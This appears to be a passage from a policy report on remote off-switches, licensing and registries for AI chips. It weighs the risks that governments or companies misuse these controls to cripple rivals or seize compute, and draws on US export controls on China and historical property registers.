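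A rule that applies to every operator can still be used to target one company. Suppose the largest operator in a country has 20,000 chips and its nearest competitor has 12,000. A limit of 15,000 chips per cluster would apply to everyone but restrict only the largest operator. This kind of targeting is difficult if the manufacturer sets the limit at the factory before anyone knows who will lead the industry, but easy if an authority can change the limit later by firmware update.

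Fixed rules also go out of date. Ansari cites a finding that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continued, a limit set at the size of today's largest training run would be only a sixty-fourth of the largest run in three years. The rule would become far stricter without anyone deciding that it should. Most designers want rules that someone can update, both for this reason and so that engineers can fix mistakes.

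The original plan for FlexHEG would have allowed updates to its rules but restricted what they could do, so that no update could, for example, make chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably could not enforce such restrictions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to recognise one, then put the definitions in firmware that nobody could ever correct. Petrie and colleagues also doubted that the people with power over the rules would agree to limit that power.

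The wiring described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* permanently fixes who grants licences, but that authority can still refuse anyone. A buyer who hears that a control is "fixed in hardware" should therefore ask whether the factory has fixed the rule or only who makes the decisions.

### Who sets the rules

A FlexHEG design could let the chip's owner set the rules. The chip would then only help its owner prove things to others, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed size. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give states no new coercive power. A government could still require such proofs by law, but it would have to use police and courts against an owner who refused, because it could not stop the chip remotely.

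An owner could also commit to a rule for a fixed period, with no way to withdraw early. For example, two rival companies might each limit their training runs for six months and check that the other had done the same. This is safer than an imposed rule because the owner consents and the restriction ends by itself. However, the consent may not be free, since a government could make the commitment a condition of buying chips and demand a new one whenever the old one was about to end.

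If one government sets the rules, it can act quickly and easily against anyone whose chips enforce them, and it can exempt itself. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign certain jobs as safe so that chips would always run them, but warn that states able to sign their own jobs could undermine an international agreement. A government with that power could keep its own AI projects running while the rules restricted everyone else's, which would bring it closer to a monopoly than shutting down a single rival would.

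The design at the far end of the range would require a quorum of states to approve each change. This would make it hard for one state to write rules that serve only its own political aims, but several states could still agree on rules that harm an outsider. The companies that own the chips would have no vote. A country that makes its own chips could also leave the arrangement by producing some without the device.

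The effect of sharing control also depends on whether states must agree to stop a chip or agree to keep it running. If an American company can run its chips with a licence from any one of five governments, it can ask France after Washington refuses, so no single government can shut it down. If all five must sign, any one of them can shut it down by refusing. Petrie and colleagues mention both arrangements. Requiring only one licence protects owners better but is weaker against dangerous AI, since a developer needs only one lenient government.

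Compulsory updates create a similar problem. Requiring a quorum of states to sign each update can stop one state from imposing a harsh new rule, but enough states could idle every chip by refusing to sign any updates.

### Limits on what the rules can reach

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the same device, suggested a remedy for updates that are too harsh or never arrive. Every chip could fall back permanently on a basic set of rules, such as a maximum cluster size, and nobody could take that option away. The 2025 report compares this to a bill of rights. A university whose chips were already in a small enough cluster could keep using them even if an authority refused to renew its licence.

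A large AI company would get much less protection. If the exempt size were 500 chips, the company with 20,000 could run 40 separate clusters, which might be enough to serve customers but not to train a leading model. An authority could therefore still deny a major rival the most important capability. The exemption could also allow dangerous work. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. If that method improves, many small clusters could do the work of a large one, and a permanent exemption would be very hard to withdraw.

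Anonymised location checks deal with a different abuse. If chips must prove their location before they will run, whoever operates the reference servers can disable one company's chips by not answering them. If the requests are anonymous, the operator cannot tell which ones to ignore. The chip could also calculate its own distance from the server and report only that it was in a permitted area. Petrie and colleagues accept that the operator could defeat this by refusing to answer anonymous requests. The operator could also punish a whole country, without knowing who owned which chip, by not answering anyone in the region.

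For that reason they suggest that chips should trust reference servers run by several states. If an American server stopped responding, a chip might still prove its location through a Japanese or Indian one. But a country would still depend on a single state if no other state had a server close enough. Each state would also have to trust the others not to vouch for smuggled chips.

Slowing chips down would prevent the sudden loss of a service and give an owner time to appeal. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes that chips should check in regularly and lose some abilities if they miss the deadline, rather than shut down at once. But even a mild penalty could decide a close race. For example, a 20 per cent cut in speed would lengthen a ten-month training run to twelve and a half months, and a company might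 lose its lead before it won its appeal.

An expiry date can protect the authority or the chip's owner, depending on what expires. When a licence runs out, the owner loses the use of the chip. Gomes wants the authority's legal mandate to run out as well unless lawmakers renew it, so that powers adopted for one emergency do not last for decades simply because nobody has repealed them. But the circuits and the signing key would still exist after the mandate ended, and a government that ignored the deadline could go on using both.

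Gomes also calls for open technical standards that any chipmaker could follow. Otherwise one company might own the only approved system and use it to keep competitors out. He would require only the connections between systems to be open and let companies patent their own designs. Petrie and colleagues go further and want the whole FlexHEG design published so that outsiders can look for hidden switches. Neither proposal limits the authority that issues licences, and a standard that works on every brand would even help it reach more chips, since customers could no longer avoid its licences by changing supplier.

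### Multilateral control and the doubts of allies

Gomes thinks these limits are not enough unless any use of the controls also requires multilateral authorisation. Under his proposal, no government, company or regulator could act alone to slow a chip, revoke its licence or restrict where it works. Civil society groups would have formal seats in the system, access to its records, and the right to challenge decisions before independent reviewers. Regional bodies such as the African Union could check compliance locally, so that countries with few chips would not simply be inspected by countries with many.

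This would make a deliberate attack by one government much harder, but other countries could not veto a failure to renew a licence. To fix this, licences would have to renew automatically unless enough members objected.

The countries with the most compute have the least reason to accept such a system. Gomes cites a 2025 estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. Both would have to give other states a say over machines they already control.

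Gomes reports that Lennart Heim, a lead author on the 2024 guardrails, wrote in a blog post that March that a controlled remote off-switch could significantly deter allies from adopting the chips, because buyers would worry about dependence and outside control. Castro made much the same objection that month while arguing against such switches altogether. Heim's objection is more awkward for supporters of the switches because he helped develop the case for governing compute.

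Sharing the keys might reassure allies, but the United States could then no longer stop a smuggled chip from working on its own authority, which was the main attraction of licensing as an export control. Allies therefore have the most reason to refuse the design that best suits American enforcement, in which the United States alone holds the keys.

Hardware alone could not fully settle allies' worries. Lawfare notes that American sanctions law can already bar American companies from doing business with a named customer, and argues that only Washington can agree to limit this power. Even if no single government could switch off an allied company's chips, the company could still lose its supplier's updates and repairs.

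### What exists so far

A reasonable objection is that most of these safeguards are only proposals. Ansari gives shared control over training runs the lowest feasibility rating, "speculative", because nobody has built a prototype. Designers have not settled who would hold the keys, what would happen if one holder failed to respond, or how long approval would take. Proposals to share authority over switching chips off are no more detailed. O'Gara and colleagues also list tampering by states, owners' privacy and cost as unsolved problems.

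FlexHEG is a little further along. The interim report described plans for a test model costing less than $5,000 a unit, which its designers did not expect to meet all their security requirements. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and that a demonstration of an early prototype succeeded that month. It adds that the device was not ready for use and that no FlexHEG projects were active when the post appeared.

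Supporters can fairly answer that some of the parts, such as signed firmware and attestation, are already on sale. Exemptions for small users, yearly reviews and court appeals need no new hardware.

But a switch controlled by one authority is much easier to build than one with shared control. A government in a hurry would probably choose something like Petrie's firmware licence, and the chips that used it could stay in service for years. Lawmakers who think the design matters could refuse to require any licence until a version with shared control works, but they would have no remote switch if an emergency came first.

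## Whether cutting off rivals' compute could produce a monopoly

If one authority could remotely shut down everyone's AI chips and used that power against competitors, their machines would stop, but the authority would not yet control AI. Gaining control would take four steps, each of which depends on conditions that may not hold.

1. It stops the chips of the rivals it has chosen. Those chips must have an off-switch, and the rivals must be unable to replace them quickly.
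2. Its own AI work continues, or the work of the companies it favours. Their chips must keep running, and their suppliers and customers must stay with them.
3. The gap grows. Progress must depend on large amounts of compute, and the rivals must be unable to copy the leader's results.
4. The gap becomes too wide to close. Either the rivals never get their chips back, or they get them back too late to catch up.

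### How much a rival's absence is worth

Suppose two companies each hold 40 per cent of the world's compute and all others together hold 20 per cent. If the first company disables the second's chips, 60 per cent of the original total is still running, and the first company holds 67 per cent of that (40 ÷ 60).

The shutdown raises the first company's share of the world's compute but gives it no more chips, so it can't train a bigger model. It still has exactly twice as much compute as the smaller companies combined. If half of the second company's chips had no off-switch, the first company's share would rise only to 50 per cent. If the first company instead took over its rival's machines, it would have 80 per cent of the world's compute and could double the size of its largest project.

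Real AI developers hold much smaller shares. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI had compute equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. Anthropic probably had over 1 million. Disabling a million of Anthropic's would have raised OpenAI's share from 10.6 to 11.3 per cent (again an illustrative calculation). Even the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's total.

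Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, mostly from these five companies. In the two-company example, a cloud company that reassigned the second company's rented machines to the first would raise the first company's share to 80 per cent without shutting down any chips.

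### What a six-month shutdown would cost

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On Epoch AI's index of AI ability, that gap was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. As an illustration, a developer that was four months behind and then made no progress for six months because its chips were off would restart ten months behind.

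A rival that was cut off would also fall behind in hardware. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, doubling about every six months. At that rate, a rival that started level with OpenAI but could add no compute for six months would end up with half as much. If both then grew at the same rate, the rival would stay six months behind, with half of OpenAI's compute.

The actual setback could be larger or smaller. Researchers whose chips are off can still read, plan experiments and rent a few machines elsewhere. But a company with nothing to sell may lose its staff and investors. Most of China's smaller AI developers are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money. An analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* called stalling "an existential risk" for them.

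A lag of this size does not create a monopoly. Chinese developers were roughly half a year behind in 2026 and still had plenty of users. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had overtaken downloads of American ones (Chan 2026). Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Many customers will accept a model several months out of date if it is cheap. The holder would probably have to cut off a rival's compute for much longer than six months, or repeatedly, to keep it out of the market.

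### How rivals could get round a shutdown

A rival may have chips that the holder's key doesn't control. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and they supply almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. A shutdown switch in Nvidia's firmware would leave most of Google's compute running. Anthropic would also keep the large cluster in Indiana where it uses chips Amazon designed.

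A rival whose compute was cut off could also rent compute from other companies. In the two-company example, if the disabled company rented all the compute that the smaller companies owned, it would recover half of what it had lost. The smaller companies would then have none for their own work, but they might earn more by renting it out than by using it.

An off-switch also cannot undo work that a rival has finished. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Anyone with enough working chips could then run it. Rivals can also learn from the leader's products by distillation, which means asking a stronger model many questions and training a weaker one on the answers. American developers tightened their defences against this in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's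 AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the gap between Chinese and Western models could widen to nine months if those defences held. Distillation is hard to eliminate, though, because anyone who buys access to a model receives answers that could be used for training.

A country can also retaliate. China has near-monopolies on some critical minerals, and The Jerusalem Post reported that it used them against the United States in the tariff war that began in 2025. Chipmakers and their suppliers need such minerals, so a government that disabled Chinese data centres might leave its own companies short of parts.

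### What would make the gap harder to close

If AI speeds up AI research, each month without compute would set a rival back further. For illustration, if the leader's AI systems made its research five times as fast, a rival shut down for six months would fall behind by 30 months of progress at today's pace. Kokotajlo's worry about small leads would then apply to a lead created on purpose. The calculation assumes that the acceleration happens during the shutdown and that the rival can't get a similar research system, for example by downloading one.

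The small number of chipmakers would also help whoever could shut off rivals' chips. A company that lost the use of its Nvidia chips and tried to buy another brand might have to wait for the same TSMC factories. Epoch AI tracks TSMC as a source of processor wafers and packaging for the leading AI chip designers.

Short licence periods would take away the rival's time to prepare. Chinese companies had years of warning about American export controls and used that time to build up stocks. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of processor wafers and memory in 2024 and 2025. If a company's chips needed a new operating licence every few hours, the company might have only a few hours to find replacements.

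Cutting off rivals' compute might also speed up concentration that is already under way. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80 per cent within five years without disabling anyone's chips. A competitor that lost six months during that growth could miss the contracts for the next round of data centres.

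### Four years of export controls on China

The United States has denied AI compute to a rival since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. These controls stop new purchases but leave chips already in Chinese data centres running, so they are slower and weaker than a working off-switch would be.

Estimates of China's share of the world's compute differ because they count different things. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate where AI compute had gone since 2022, and put about 10 per cent in China and 72 per cent in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counted chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It estimated the equivalent of 2.8 million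 H100s, with a plausible range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The 2.8 million figure is 14 per cent of Epoch AI's world total of 20 million.

Much of that compute reached Chinese developers despite the controls. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, attributed nearly a quarter of China's supply to remote access and another fifth to smuggling. Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling is higher, at about a third of China's total. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reported that TSMC had also made about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's processing, for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Those dies could together provide about as much compute as a million H100s.

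Even with these leaks, Chinese developers ran short of compute. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* (Hindustan Times, November 2026) reports that engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba said research had repeatedly slowed in the past year, partly for lack of compute. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers soon after it released its main model in July. In November, DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read to free more chips for training.

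But after four years of controls, the best Chinese models were only about six months behind. Chan thinks that more efficient models, smuggling, overseas compute and distillation probably explain this. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which built two well-known models using the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China to comply with earlier American limits.

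The six-month figure is a poor measure of what the controls achieved, because nobody knows where Chinese developers would have been without them. They also had less money than American companies. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China's own restrictions on the H200 have added to the chip shortage.

The export controls show that a determined country can keep competing in AI when it is only partly cut off from compute. They are weaker evidence about an off-switch that also worked on smuggled and rented chips, because those chips supplied nearly half of China's compute by the Institute for Progress's estimate.

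### Whether denial creates a new supplier

Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025 Chinese chips had 41 per cent, according to figures cited by Chan, and the bank UBS thinks they could have nearly 90 per cent in 2028. Chan told Congress that export controls had slowed China's AI development in the near term but might speed up its chipmaking in the longer term. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little current or historical evidence that a performance gap created by such controls lasts long.

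Epoch AI was much more pessimistic about China's prospects for this decade. It estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output would equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's main difficulty is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If it could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

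Chinese chipmakers could win most of their home market and still produce far too few chips, because American controls have also limited the size of that market. For a shutdown lasting months, Epoch AI's production figures matter most, since no country could build a chip industry in that time. The historical argument is stronger if the holder wants a monopoly lasting decades. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire, treats Huawei's weakness as a reason to keep the controls. Some American lawmakers want to go further with a bill called the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict the sale and maintenance of chipmaking equipment for China, The Standard reported.

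DeepSeek may soon show whether Chinese developers can train a leading model on chips that no American key could switch off. In 2025 it delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). By November 2026 it was training its next main model, V5, on Huawei chips. Even if that works, Chinese developers may not be able to get enough of these chips.

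### The November limits on rented compute

The US rule of 16 November 2026 was meant to close the largest remaining gap. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, relayed a forecast that without the rule, remote access would supply a third of China's compute by the end of 2027. Under the rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs an American export licence for its chips if it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) put the limit at about 750 H100s' worth. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

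The rule quickly affected companies outside China. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia told Dell and Supermicro, which build its chips into servers, to stop shipping the servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A cloud company executive quoted in Head Topics' *Nvidia halts server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) said nobody knew how to apply for the new licence and described "sheer chaos in the region". Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit to Aolani, a Singapore company that had planned to rent compute to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

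American data centre operators are exempt from the licences that the rule requires for shipments to Malaysia and other countries, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, so they can keep expanding there while local competitors wait for permission. This is a mild version of the second step towards a monopoly, in which the holder's own side keeps operating, although that was not the rule's stated purpose.

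In China, Tencent's president said its model training would slow. But the founder of an education technology company told AFP, in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, that companies building products with AI had barely noticed, because very few train their own models. The rule had been in force for only a few weeks by early December, and Chinese developers were already looking for compute in other countries. The rule's effect on the gap between Chinese and American models may not be clear until well into 2027.

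### States, companies and chipmakers as users of the switch

A state that cuts off a rival state's compute widens its national lead, but doesn't give any one company a monopoly. If all the compute in China stopped, the American share of the compute still running would rise from 72 to 80 per cent (72 ÷ 90, an illustrative calculation), but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others would still be competing with each other. The US government could create a monopoly only by also merging these companies or taking control of them.

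States also find it hard to keep denying rivals chips when doing so costs their own companies money. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened US controls by replacing a presumption of refusal for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. The rule limited shipments of each product to half the volume sold for use in the United States. Ten months later the government was tightening its rules again.

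A government acting against a company on its own territory would meet less resistance, because the company has no minerals to withhold and no chip factory to fall back on. Its engineers and customers could move to a competitor within weeks, so the company the government favoured could gain them as well as compute.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the American government sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company transferred its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including people inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Export law alone was enough to disrupt a domestic company, but the letter did not stop Anthropic's chips, and the company could presumably go on training new models. An off-switch would have let the government stop the training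 too. To benefit from Anthropic's absence, the government would still have needed another company or a project of its own.

A chipmaker that only sells chips would have the weakest motive to cut off an AI company's compute. If Nvidia disabled a customer's machines, it would lose that customer's business and give others good reason to switch brands. Google has a stronger motive because it designs chips, rents them to Anthropic and trains competing models. If it declined to renew a contract with Anthropic, it would hurt a rival and gain compute for itself. Anthropic has reduced this risk by also renting from Amazon, CoreWeave and xAI. xAI is also a competitor, but it would lose up to $15 billion a year in rent if it evicted Anthropic.

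## What a registry adds to the power to seize

A government that wants to use a rival's chips, not just stop them, has to get into the buildings that house them. A compute registry would give their locations. How much this helps depends mainly on how small a cluster the registry covers, because the largest data centres are easy to find without one.

### What the entries would contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed specification of a registry. This draft treaty by MIRI researchers would halt work on superintelligence and give each country 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Each entry would list the cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Countries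 would update the registry at least every 90 days.

Other proposals would also record chip sales or the work the chips do. Each field in such a registry would help both an inspector and an official who wanted to seize the chips.

| Field | What it would let an official do |
|---|---|
| Chip identity | Trace a chip's history, or send a stop command to that chip alone |
| Owner | Pick out one company's chips and serve it with an order |
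| Site | Send inspectors or police, and judge how many people to send |
| Transfers | Follow chips that an owner sells or moves before a seizure |
| Cluster size and connections | Choose sites that could train a large model without rewiring |
| Workload | See which machines are training a model, and perhaps wait until it is nearly finished |

The draft treaty does not require governments to name the companies that own the clusters they declare to the treaty body. A government would probably still need those names itself to compile the list.

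Workload records are the most intrusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one version, called compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips have done and shows that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden training run. For example, 1,000 chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the owner can account for 700,000 of them, at most 20,000 went on undeclared work. The inspector would need to check the accounts, perhaps by rerunning some of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust.

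### Executive Order 14110

The revoked American order of October 2023 required much less. It directed the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster report its location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set its own threshold, the duty covered clusters in a single data centre that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s at the speed Scher and colleagues give for the chip. The company with 20,000 chips in the earlier example would not have had to report them.

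In January 2024 the department sent a compulsory survey to developers of advanced models. In September it proposed detailed rules (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would notify it every quarter of their large clusters and training runs, including any planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer its questions. Officials would therefore learn of some clusters before they were built. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

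The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act, which is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. The department wanted the information partly to learn about the safety of AI models and partly because, it said, the government must be ready to make sure that defence companies could get such models.

The Act forbids officials to disclose what companies report unless the president decides that keeping it secret would be contrary to the national defence. This protects a company from competitors but gives little protection against a president who wants to use the information.

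The order also required the department to propose rules for rented compute, under which foreign resellers of American cloud services would verify their foreign customers' identities. The resellers would record customers' payment sources, email addresses and telephone numbers, and the internet address and time of each login. With these records, an official could have a cloud provider cut off a particular customer without knowing which chips the customer was using.

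### The January 2026 export rule

The next administration's export rule of January 2026 requires some similar information. An exporter seeking case-by-case review of a sale to China or Macau must provide the details of customer checks and site security mentioned earlier, and list any remote users in, or with parent companies based in, eight places including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass models trained on them to users missing from the application unless the Bureau of Industry and Security agrees.

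These requirements are much narrower than the chip controls in Plan A, though Astral Codex Ten considers them a substantial part of the way there. They apply only to chips up to roughly the H200's level, and only when an exporter wants to avoid a presumption that the bureau will refuse the sale. The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year. The resulting files would describe chips in China, where American police cannot seize them. A description of how a site is guarded would be far more useful to a government planning to take over data centres at home.

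Since 2024, the European Union's energy-efficiency law has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report details such as location and energy use to a European database. As an illustration, 500 kilowatts could run about 400 AI chips at the power use per chip of the Amazon cluster described earlier. The database was designed to track energy, so it lists data centres rather than individual chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is closer to an inventory of chips, but it is run by a company rather than a public authority.

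### Registers that would reach small clusters

The ledger of chip transfers that Sastry and colleagues propose would help auditors work out who was responsible when a chip went missing. Because so few factories can make advanced chips, the ledger could show quite precisely how much compute each company had. A secret factory for unregistered chips would be very hard to build.

Before anyone set up a registry, Sastry and colleagues wanted an answer to how "corrupt or oppressive policymakers" might misuse it. They also noted that governments already track many transactions. American businesses, for instance, must report cash payments of more than $10,000. But a cash report describes a past payment, while an up-to-date chip registry would show where valuable machines are now.

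The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, is roughly 6,000 times lower than the American order's. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because very few individuals own that many chips. But the threshold would cover a university department with three ordinary AI servers of eight chips each.

The treaty would also require owners to give 14 days' notice and get approval from its technical body before moving registered chips. The United States and China could each veto that body's decisions, so either could stop a Brazilian university from selling its cluster to another university.

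Small clusters might also have to move into larger data centres, where their owners would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this is too burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. Moving the chips would help a government seize them more than the list itself would, because the owners would no longer have physical possession. The draft's commentary says that chips gathered in fewer places are "easier to surveil and strike" and counts this as an advantage because it would deter cheating. It also suggests that the US government could bring the chips together through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation.

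### What officials could find without a list

Epoch AI already publishes a ranking of the largest AI data centres by power capacity. Scher and colleagues think that sites with computing power equivalent to more than 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably track those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The American order therefore covered only clusters that officials could probably have found anyway, though it would have given them better figures for computing power. The draft treaty would give officials far more new information.

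A government can also compile a list quickly. It can order owners to report, obtain distributors' sales records, and question the technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues expect it to locate the large sites within days or weeks. They allow 120 days for a full register, so an existing one might save roughly that much time on the smaller sites. During those months, an owner who feared seizure could go to court, sell the chips or hide them.

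Suppose a country has a million AI chips, with 800,000 in 20 large data centres and the other 200,000 in 400 small ones with 500 chips each. A government that took over the 20 large sites would have 80 per cent of the country's compute, but its opponents could still use the rest.

Those small sites could still do substantial training. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about how efficiently chips are used, 500 H100s could in about 70 days match the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model in 2025. The result would be well behind the best models of 2026, but a newspaper or an opposition party would have an AI system that the government did not control.

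A registry would give the government the addresses of all 400 sites. Seizing them would take 20 times as many raids as the large sites did, and would add only a quarter to the compute it had already seized. A government that wanted more compute might not bother. If it wanted to leave its opponents with none, the registry would be much more useful, especially if the chips had an off-switch and the registry held their identity numbers, because the government could then disable all 400 sites remotely. For small holdings, a registry therefore adds more to the power to deny compute than to the power to seize it.

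Raising the threshold would protect these reserves but weaken the safety case for a registry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because secret sites may be hard to find and training a model across many sites may become easier. It concludes that inspectors may need to monitor even relatively small data centres. A group secretly building dangerous AI and a group trying to keep some independence from its government might both rely on 500 chips in an ordinary building.

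With a list of chips abroad, a government knows where to direct diplomatic pressure or sabotage, but the host country still controls access to the buildings that hold them. The list would also attract spies, as would a central record of location checks. Sastry and colleagues warned that a regulator's own staff could take what they knew to a competing company or country.

### When governments have used lists of property

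Before the First World War, British officials carried out a census of horses suitable for the army. When war began in August 1914, the army took well over 100,000 horses from farms and businesses in about two weeks and paid the owners. Without the census, it could still have taken horses, but it would have had to find suitable ones first. The army could use the horses almost at once, as a government could use a working cluster if it had the staff to run it.

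A German decree of April 1938 required Jews to declare their property if it was worth more than 5,000 Reichsmarks. It also allowed Hermann Göring, who directed the government's economic plan, to decide how declared property should serve the German economy. After the pogrom of November 1938, the government demanded a billion Reichsmarks from Germany's Jews as a collective punishment. It initially set each person's share at 20 per cent of the wealth they had declared.

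The United States has kept a federal register of machine guns and certain other weapons since the National Firearms Act of 1934 and has never used it for a general confiscation. When Congress banned the sale of newly made machine guns to civilians in 1986, it let owners keep the machine guns they had already lawfully registered.

Rival states have exchanged even more sensitive lists. Scher and colleagues cite the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the coordinates of their strategic weapons. Neither side used the coordinates to attack, presumably because the other could have retaliated.

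These cases suggest that a register is more likely to lead to confiscation when the government badly wants the property and the owners cannot resist, though there are too few cases to show how often it happens. The British army urgently needed horses, while the American government already has plenty of machine guns. American gun owners can resist through the courts, their votes and a powerful lobby. The Nazi government had stripped German Jews of nearly all legal protection before it took the wealth they had declared.

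In an AI race, the government would want as many chips as it could get, so chips would be more like horses than machine guns. Large technology companies could fight a seizure in court, but a university or a small company would find that harder. Any owner would have much less protection if their government had stopped obeying its courts.

### Registers that reveal less

Dividing the registry between two agencies could limit misuse. One agency would record which company bought each chip, and the other would record which chips were at each site. An official would need both records to find a particular company's machines, and a court could decide when to let the agencies combine them. Separating the records would slow smuggling investigations, and nobody would notice a suspicious mismatch unless they already had a reason to ask for both. A president who controlled both agencies could also order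 them to share their records. The division would protect owners better if one of the agencies were outside the president's control, for example in another country.

Another approach is to publish totals without names. The European database already does this for each country and for the EU as a whole. Suppose chipmakers report that they delivered a million chips to a country, and the owners there declare 940,000. The totals show that 60,000 are missing but not who has them, so investigators would have to start again with sales records. Totals can also unintentionally reveal details of a single site, if it is the only data centre in its region. An agency still has to collect the individual returns, and if it keeps them, the government can use them even though the public cannot.

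Cryptographic commitments would leave the details with the owner. The owner writes a record, *m*, of a chip's identity, site and date, and adds a long random number, *r*. A standard mathematical function, *H*, turns the two into a short code, *c* = *H*(*m*, *r*), which the owner sends to the regulator. The code reveals nothing useful about the record, because the random number prevents an official from guessing likely combinations of chip and site and testing each one. If a court later orders the owner to reveal *m* and *r*, the regulator recalculates the code. If it matches, the owner has not changed the record since sending the code.

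A matching code does not prove that the record was true, so inspectors would still have to open some records and count the chips. If 5 per cent of the records were false and inspectors opened 50 at random, they would have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. But inspectors could not search the sealed records for a stolen chip's serial number. An owner could also destroy the random numbers and accept the punishment. Storing copies with a court would prevent that, but anyone who took over the court's files could read the whole register.

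Records of what chips are doing could work in a similar way. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would keep secure logs, which a developer could later show to inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses zero-knowledge checks, which confirm that a chip has followed a rule without revealing what the chip is computing. These checks would let inspectors enforce rules agreed in advance, but could miss a danger that nobody had thought to write a rule for.

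A simpler registry would record only a chip's approximate location. Export officials mostly need to know which country a chip is in, and the timing checks described earlier can often establish that without revealing an address. But if a chip turned up in the wrong country, investigators would have to find the building by other means, and asking the owner for the address would give a smuggler time to move the chip.

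## What happened when other remote controls were used

No government or company has publicly used an off-switch on an AI chip, so the closest evidence of how people use such a power comes from farm machinery, satellite internet and office email.

### Stolen farm machinery

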